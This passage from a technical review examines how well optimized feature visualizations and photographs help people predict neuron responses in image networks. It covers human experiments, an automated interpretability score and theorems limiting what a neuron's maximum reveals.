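Some observations by Borowski and colleagues fit the second explanation. Looking through the channels one by one, they had the impression that the difficult ones tended to have diverse reference images. For one channel, only four of ten people were right with optimized images, whereas nine were right with photographs. For another channel, it was the other way round. These are the extremes of 45 channels with ten answers each, so chance may have exaggerated the differences. Still, the observations suggest that variety is a problem in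 photographs too, and that a person given nine varied images has to work out which belong together. Methods that separate facets could do this sorting in advance.

### Photographs that excite the neuron less

The two photographs in these trials came from opposite ends of the ranking, which makes the task as easy as possible. *Scale Alone* also tested two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, using the same reference images. When the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy with optimized reference images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with reference photographs also fell sharply, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

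The authors considered whether this harder task was fair. If a unit's activations formed separate peaks, each with a different kind of image, the reference images and test photographs might come from different peaks. The authors found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the reference and test images probably reflect the same behaviour.

A unit can have a strong facet and a weaker one whose activations overlap. CLIP's East Africa neuron, for example, responds most strongly to flags and country names, and moderately to images of people. These responses could easily form one smooth distribution, yet nine reference images of flags would not help anyone predict the response to a portrait. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from facets missing from the reference images. One could test this by checking whether the errors concentrate on test photographs that look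 unlike all nine references.

People were also worse at judging their own understanding with optimized images. Their more confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when they saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw optimized images.

### Covering part of a photograph

According to *Feature Visualization*, optimized images can separate what causes a response from what only appears alongside the cause, but asking people to choose between two photographs doesn't test this. In an example from *Scale Alone*, a unit detects feathers, so the photographs that activate it most would show birds. Someone who wrongly believes that the unit detects beaks would still correctly pick the photograph of a bird.

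Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task in which this mistake should matter. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. One square covers the part whose loss reduces the activation most, and the other covers the part whose loss reduces it least. Participants had to pick the copy that excites the channel more. For example, someone who knows that the channel responds to feathers should pick the copy in which the feathers are visible.

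The experiment covered 18 channels of GoogLeNet, with 50 people in each of five groups:

- Nine optimized images, made with the diversity term, led to 68% correct answers.
- Nine photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four optimized images, and nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all led to 66% or 67%.
- With no reference images, participants were right 60% of the time.

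The optimized images thus had no significant advantage in the task that should have suited them best. Showing both kinds of image together, as researchers often do, didn't help either. Much of the accuracy came from common sense, since a person who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right about 63% of the time.

In an earlier online experiment by the same team, participants chose between two different photographs and scored 19 points higher with reference photographs than with optimized images. In this task, both options were copies of one photograph, so matching the general scene no longer helped, and participants did about as well with either kind of reference image. This suggests that some of the photographs' earlier lead came from their resemblance to the correct answer.

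The task may also have been too coarse to show a difference. The covering square's sides were 40% as long as the image's, so it could easily hide both a bird's feathers and its beak. Two authors who knew exactly what the task required scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies' activations differed more. Smaller covers that follow the outline of one feature would better test whether an image has isolated the cause of the neuron's response.

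Newer kinds of optimized image may help people predict responses better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same task with 174 participants in four groups, one of which saw no visualizations. Both the type of visualization and the network predicted whether people chose correctly. The paper adds that it may be unwise to test one neuron at a time, and suggests repeating the experiment with directions such as those CRAFT finds.

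Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with 58 people. For hidden neurons, participants rated how well an optimized image reflected the photographs that excite the neuron. This task favours VITAL because its search copies the statistics of such photographs. An image can resemble them without isolating what the neuron responds to. VITAL also did best in another test, where people chose between options.

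### The dispute between photographs and optimized images

One objection to the 2020 experiment is that the reference photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs and came from the same ranking. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are usually meant to help people understand how a network behaves on natural inputs. They add that supporters of optimization often see its independence from natural images as an advantage, because it is supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, optimized images should help people predict the response to a photograph, but they helped less than other photographs did.

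The reply holds for prediction. A person can predict whether a channel will respond to a new photograph of a bird by looking for either feathers or a bird. The difference matters when feathers appear without a bird, for instance on a hat. Extremely activating photographs will rarely include such cases, so a person can do well in the test with a wrong idea of what causes the response.

The optimized images are also at a disadvantage because they excite the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs do, so they exaggerate whatever the channel detects. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

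*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) provides evidence that photographs do mislead about the cause of a response. It studies features that sparse autoencoders found in the image-processing parts of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. In the usual method, researchers show a model the five photographs that activate a feature most and ask it to describe what they have in common. In steering, they instead show the model a blank white image, add the feature's direction to its internal activations, and ask it to describe the image.

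For one feature, photographs produced a description of a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering produced a description of thin, tangled branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. Even with heatmaps marking where the feature was active, the photograph method produced a description of an animal instead of the background for 125 of the 300, in each model. These features were selected for disagreement, so the error must be less common among features in general.

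Hiding the inactive parts of the photographs, instead of marking the active ones, reduced such errors to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. Masking the photographs therefore prevents most errors of this kind without any optimization. It won't help if the feature that causes the response and the one that accompanies it occupy the same place, as the colour and shape of a pepper do.

Steering alone was not a better method overall. Ferrando and colleagues generated new images from each description and compared how strongly these images and random photographs activated the feature. For Gemma 3, the generated image activated it more strongly 68% of the time with steering, 79% with the photographs and heatmaps, and 84% with both the photographs and steering. Adding a second source of evidence about the cause therefore seems to improve on photographs alone. However, the descriptions came from language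 models, and steering doesn't produce an image. These results don't show whether optimized images could help people in the same way, and mixing both kinds of image gave no sign of this benefit in the experiment with covered photographs.

### A score without participants

Experiments with people are expensive, so most units in most networks will never be part of one. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. It performs the original task, the choice between two photographs, and the probability of a correct choice is

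p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here q⁺ is the photograph that excites the unit more, q⁻ is the one that excites it less, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the sets of strongest and weakest reference images. The similarity s between a photograph and a set is the average of its similarities to the images in that set. σ converts the result into a probability, and α controls the program's confidence. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

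The scores correlate with people's results at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. Random variation in people's answers would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82 for individual units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then tested 236 people on them. The predicted accuracy was about 0.99 for the easy units and 0.6 for the hard ones, and people's actual accuracy was close to both.

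They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the reference images. Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores. GoogLeNet scored as the most interpretable, so the experiments on its channels may overstate how well people can understand units in other networks. An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between units and sparse autoencoder features, although *DUNE* found large differences on its own measures.

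The score has a weakness where facets are concerned, because it averages over the reference images. Suppose that two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they show the same facet and 0.2 if they don't. A photograph of fruit has an average similarity of 0.8 to nine images of fruit. If the set contains four images of fruit and five shop fronts, the average is only

(4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 9 ≈ 0.47

A person could match the photograph to just one of the four images of fruit. Using the highest similarity instead of the average would imitate this, and would give 0.8 in both cases. A low score could therefore mean that a unit has several clear facets rather than none. But the score predicts people's results almost as well as possible, so people may also find mixed reference sets difficult.

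### A test for separated facets

None of these experiments used images made to show separate facets, such as those from the 2016 clusters or from the face and text probes for CLIP. The sets made with a diversity term come closest, but nothing ensures that each image shows a single facet or that the set covers them all. The eight people who picked out the odd photograph for O'Mahony and colleagues judged whether a group has a common theme and didn't have to predict activations.

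The existing task would also be a poor way to detect a missing facet. Suppose 90% of the photographs that most excite a grocery store neuron show fruit and 10% show shop fronts. Someone who has only learned about fruit would be right about every photograph of fruit and could guess half of the rest correctly, scoring 95%. Showing the images that excite the neuron least would raise the score further, because people could use them to rule out wrong answers.

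A better experiment would begin with neurons whose strongly and moderately activating photographs people have sorted by hand, as Goh and colleagues did for CLIP, so that the groups don't depend on the method under test. It would use the same number of test photographs from each facet and report each facet's results separately. In the grocery store example, the person who knows only about fruit would drop to 75% overall, with 100% for fruit and 50% for shop fronts. *Scale Alone* collected 30 answers per unit, which leaves a standard error of up to 9 points, so this experiment would need at least 30 answers per facet.

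The wrong option in each trial should resemble one of the facets but activate the neuron only weakly. For the grocery store neuron, it could be an image of a bowl of fruit on a kitchen table, if that image's activation is low. The reference images should not include weakly activating ones, and a control group should see uninformative images instead of the strongly activating ones, as in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

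Five groups of participants would then each see nine reference images:

- optimized images from an ordinary search
- optimized images made with a diversity term
- optimized images of separate facets, arranged in labelled groups
- the same images in random order
- photographs of the same facets, arranged in labelled groups

Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether sorting makes varied images easier to read. Comparing the third and fifth would show whether optimization adds anything once the facets are known. Photographs could well lead to better predictions again, since the test images are photographs. The groups should therefore also predict how the neuron's response changes when a single feature is covered, such as the fruit in a photograph of a shop, which would be a fairer test of optimized images.

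Colin and colleagues offer another task that participants can't solve by elimination. They click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. In the study, 377 people saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results can't show which of these helped. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, although people located its features less accurately than those of the five other networks. A test of facets should therefore rely on participants' clicks and choices rather than on how clear the images seem to them.

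The test should also include some neurons that respond best to a combination of features, like the cells in the mouse visual cortex that prefer two different patterns side by side. Separated images should make predictions worse for these neurons. If they improved predictions for every neuron, the likely reason would be that people find tidy images easier to use, whether or not the neuron has separate facets.

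## What a maximum can reveal about a neuron's response to photographs

The experiments with people don't explain why optimized images help so little in predicting a neuron's response to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024) look for reasons that don't depend on human eyesight. They compare how a network processes optimized images and photographs, and prove limits on what anyone could predict from a neuron's maximum.

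### Comparing the two kinds of image inside the network

The class neuron for "cat" can respond equally strongly to a photograph and an optimized image even if they excite quite different neurons in the layers before it. According to Geirhos and colleagues, an image that explains how the network processes photographs should excite neurons in those earlier layers similar to the ones photographs excite. If photographs of cats activate neurons that respond to paws, a good optimized image for "cat" should activate those neurons too.

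They tested this on Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images for each class neuron with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Class neurons suit the test because we know from the labels what each one should detect.

For any two images, one can list a layer's activations and compute Spearman's rank correlation r. This replaces each activation by its rank within its own list and measures how well the ranks agree. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues averaged r over three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and an optimized image with a photograph of its class. They then scaled the third average by the other two:

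similarity = (r_optimized − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

If the averages in some layer were 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for the optimized images, the similarity score would be 0.1. The score is 1 when the optimized images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when the optimized images resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do.

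The similarity stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the lowest layers, which respond to simple features such as edges. But the low scores extend to layers whose neurons respond to parts of objects, where a synthetic image of a cat should resemble photographs of cats. The rise near the end should count for less as evidence that the network processes these images like photographs, because maximizing a neuron in the last layer also pushes the layers just before it towards values typical of the class.

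Comparing all the validation photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years, so the team compared a sample of pairs. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. To test whether any unfamiliar image would score badly, the team repeated the comparison with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, whose photographs show things outside all of ImageNet's classes. In both sets, two photographs of the same class produced far more similar activations than an optimized image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the optimized images' low scores, though these images may be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

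This is one network and one way of making images, and Geirhos and colleagues note that other networks might give different results.

### What the check can miss

In their view, an image must pass the check to be trustworthy, but passing is not enough. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a neuron responds only to the grass. An optimized image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the check, but it could mislead a viewer into thinking the neuron detects cows.

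The check could also reject a good image, because it gives every neuron in a layer the same weight, including those that don't affect the class neuron. If the class neuron detects cows and ignores grass, a cow on a blank background explains it better than a cow in a field. But the image with the blank background wouldn't activate the grass neurons that photographs of cows excite, so it could fail the check. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the class neuron, as *PURE* does for its clusters, would reduce this problem.

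Facets create another difficulty, because an image that mixes them can score higher than an image of only one. Suppose that half of the grocery store photographs show fruit and half show shop fronts, and that the two kinds activate separate neurons in some layer. Cosine similarity, one of the alternatives that Geirhos and colleagues tried, is 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 for two of different kinds, so the average across the class is 0.5. An optimized image of fruit alone also averages 0.5 with these photographs, but a mixed image that activates both groups equally has a similarity of 0.71 with every one. If photographs of other classes score 0, the scaled similarity is 1 for the fruit image and 1.41 for the mixed one.

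So the check can give a mixture a higher score than a faithful picture of one facet. Sorting the photographs by facet and comparing each image only with photographs of its own facet would reverse the order, with the pure image scoring 1 and the mixture 0.71.

### Images that begin as photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method whose images do well on the check. The search begins with a photograph x₀ and raises the neuron's activation a, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's activations in another layer:

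x* = argmax [a(x) − λ ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖]

Here g(x) is that layer's activation vector, and early layers worked best. The search applies the same random crops to both images at each step. With Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's, conventional optimized images again did badly. The new images resembled photographs of their class even more than those photographs resembled one another. An image could get such a score by exaggerating what most photographs of its class share, much as the mixture does in the grocery store example.

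The scores depend heavily on λ, the weight of the penalty that keeps activations in an early layer close to a real photograph's. With a high λ, the image stays close to the starting photograph and scores very well in early layers but worse in later ones. With λ at zero, the image drifts towards a conventional optimized image, and the scores fall. The penalty therefore accounts for part of the success. The later layers are a fairer test because the penalty doesn't act on them directly.

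As in the 2016 method, the starting photograph largely determines which facet appears and creates a risk of seeing one that isn't there. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and increased the "school bus" neuron's activation, the picture changed substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that shows only the areas that contributed to the neuron's response to the original photograph. In a test on photographs unlike a feature's usual top examples, people predicted correctly 58% of the time with these images, 56% with the top photographs and 50% with no explanation.

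More recent methods also use information from photographs, but this doesn't guarantee a high score. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, ignores where in the image activations occur. Because the check compares activations position by position, an image could match VITAL's statistics and still score poorly. The samples in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* looked clear to raters, but a clear image can still excite unusual neurons in the network's intermediate layers.

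### Predicting a neuron from its two extremes

A better regularizer might make the network's internal activations for optimized images more similar to those for photographs. But the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues concern a limitation that would remain even if the search were perfect.

In the theorems, a neuron is a function f that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. A visualization provides the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. A decoder is any rule, applied by a person or a program, that uses this information to predict the activation for every other image. It is evaluated by its largest error on any image.

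Proposition 1 describes a decoder that uses neither image and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, so its error can't exceed half the range. If activations run from 0 to 1, it predicts 0.5 and is off by at most 0.5.

Theorem 1 proves that no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the range for neural networks in general. For any neuron and any decoder, there is a neuron with the same four facts on which the decoder's error is at least that large.

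Two neurons can have the same minimum and maximum activations at the same inputs but respond differently in between. For example, suppose two neurons take a single pixel x as input, and both have an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The "late" neuron stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1. The "early" neuron rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. A decoder given only these two inputs and their activations has to make the same prediction for both neurons. At x = 0.5, the late neuron outputs 0 and the early neuron outputs 1, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

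Theorem 2 covers an easier task, predicting only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Again, no decoder can be correct for both neurons in the same pair, because at x = 0.5 either answer is wrong for one of them.

Knowing more about the neuron helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What one knows about the neuron | Can one predict its activation, even roughly? | Can one predict whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
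|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| The network fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
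| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A neuron's maximum does not guarantee an accurate prediction of its response to photographs, but some cases are better than others. For convex functions, the unavoidable error in the proof is a quarter of the range instead of half. A limit L on the rate of change can even determine the response completely. With L = 1, the only function that gets from 0 to 1 on the single pixel is a straight line, whereas L = 2 allows both the early and the late neuron.

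The row for several inputs is surprising, since nothing could be much simpler than a weighted sum. Take two neurons that look at two pixels:

P = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

Q = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Neurons P and Q both output 1 when the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, and both output 0 in the opposite case. When both pixels are 1, P outputs 0.9 and Q outputs 0.1. The image that maximizes either neuron shows the sign of each weight but not its size, because every pixel goes to one end of its range. For neurons this simple, limiting the image's overall intensity instead of each pixel's range, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, would make the maximizing image proportional to the weights and so distinguish P from Q.

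### A second peak just below the first

The theorem applies directly to facets. Imagine a row of images numbered from x = 0 to x = 1, with a shop front at 0.25 and rows of fruit at 0.75. Neuron A responds only around the shop front, while neuron B has a second peak at the fruit:

A(x) = max(0, 1 − 4·|x − 0.25|)

B(x) = A(x) + 0.99 · max(0, 1 − 4·|x − 0.75|)

| Image | x | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
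| Start of the row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop front | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows of fruit | 0.75 | 0 | 0.99 |

Both neurons have a minimum of 0, for example at the start of the row, and a maximum of 1 at the shop front. A perfect search would return the same picture for both, and nobody could tell from it whether fruit leaves the neuron inactive or excites it almost fully. A regularizer that slightly favoured fruit could move B's best image to 0.75, but then the shop front would be missing.

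An imperfect search can do better here, because gradient ascent on B stops at the fruit if it starts in the right half of the row. With nine random starts, the chance of missing the fruit is 1 in 512. But a researcher who kept only the strongest result would discard the fruit, because its activation is 0.99 and the maximum is 1.

Bladon and Bent give another reason not to select by activation alone. In their images for a face-selective brain area, the run with the highest predicted response did not give the clearest face. They recommend looking at the results of several runs and choosing representative images. This favours recognizable images and could remove a real facet that nobody expected, so publishing the whole set would be safer.

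### What several maxima add

Geirhos and colleagues say the impossibility results also apply to sets of images, because two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently, even near those maxima. Such a set can still establish something about facets, but this is inferred from the theory rather than proved in it.

The fruit image and its measured activation of 0.99 together rule out neuron A. Each additional image with a high activation proves one more strong response, so images of different types of input can support the claim that a neuron has at least two facets, but not that it has only two, because the searches may have missed a third peak.

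The width of each peak also remains unknown. Suppose neuron C has the same two peaks as B, but its fruit peak is ten times narrower. Suppose also that the optimized image exaggerates the fruit, so real photographs of fruit lie at 0.70 instead of 0.75. Neuron B would respond to these photographs with 0.79, while C would not respond at all. The optimized images and their activations would still be identical for both neurons, so only measuring the responses to photographs of fruit could distinguish them.

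Two images also wouldn't show how a neuron responds to images between them. It might respond to two separate types of input or to a continuous range, as the model complex cell does with stripes in any position. Testing intermediate images would reveal its response only to the images tested.

If the activation's rate of change had a known limit L, measuring one image would also put bounds on the activations of nearby images. With L = 4, an activation of 0.99 at x = 0.75 guarantees at least 0.79 at 0.70, which excludes neuron C. On a single row, a few dozen measurements could then describe the whole neuron fairly well. But a full image has 155,000 values, and dividing the range of each into a low half and a high half gives 2^155,000 regions, too many for any set of images to cover. In practice, one has to concentrate on the regions where photographs lie, and the maxima don't indicate where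 those are.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems may set too strict a standard for a trained network. They require a guarantee for every function in a class and count the worst error on any possible image, including noise that no camera would produce. A decoder can be useful without meeting that standard. For the early and late neurons, predicting x gives an average error of 0.25, compared with 0.375 for always predicting 0.5, although the worst error is 0.5 for both.

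Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, but argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could produce. They leave open how often it does. People could also predict responses better than chance without contradicting the theorems. A person's way of reading the images may happen to give correct predictions for a particular neuron, but they can't tell whether it does from the images alone. They might be able to if they also knew something about the training data or procedure.

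The theory suggests that neurons closer to linear should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1. Starting from strongly activating photographs, they ran the usual search and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. For a linear neuron, it would not turn at all. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be the ones people had understood better in an earlier experiment (correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line overall, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues consider the evidence very preliminary.

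Other evidence from trained networks suggests that the gap between a neuron's maximum and the rest of its behaviour occurs in practice. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from those that produce the highest, and one can't reliably predict them from the highest ones. They therefore describe a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts. For the grocery store neuron, such a description could give fruit a large weight and shop fronts a smaller one, whereas a single maximum would show only the fruit.

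An extreme image can also be atypical for a purely statistical reason, which *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a "typical-set mismatch". If one draws each of an image's 155,000 values independently from a bell curve centred on grey, the most probable image is plain grey, yet practically every image drawn will be noisy. Likewise, the image that best balances activation and naturalness need not resemble the many slightly less favourable images that a neuron responds to. Drawing samples instead of searching for the best image avoids this mismatch.

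Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a network can change its optimized images while barely affecting its behaviour on photographs. They recommend using optimized images to explore a network rather than to confirm what it does, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. They also recommend running their check on any new method. If an optimized image suggests a second facet, the next step is to collect photographs that show the facet and similar ones that lack it, then measure the neuron's response to both.
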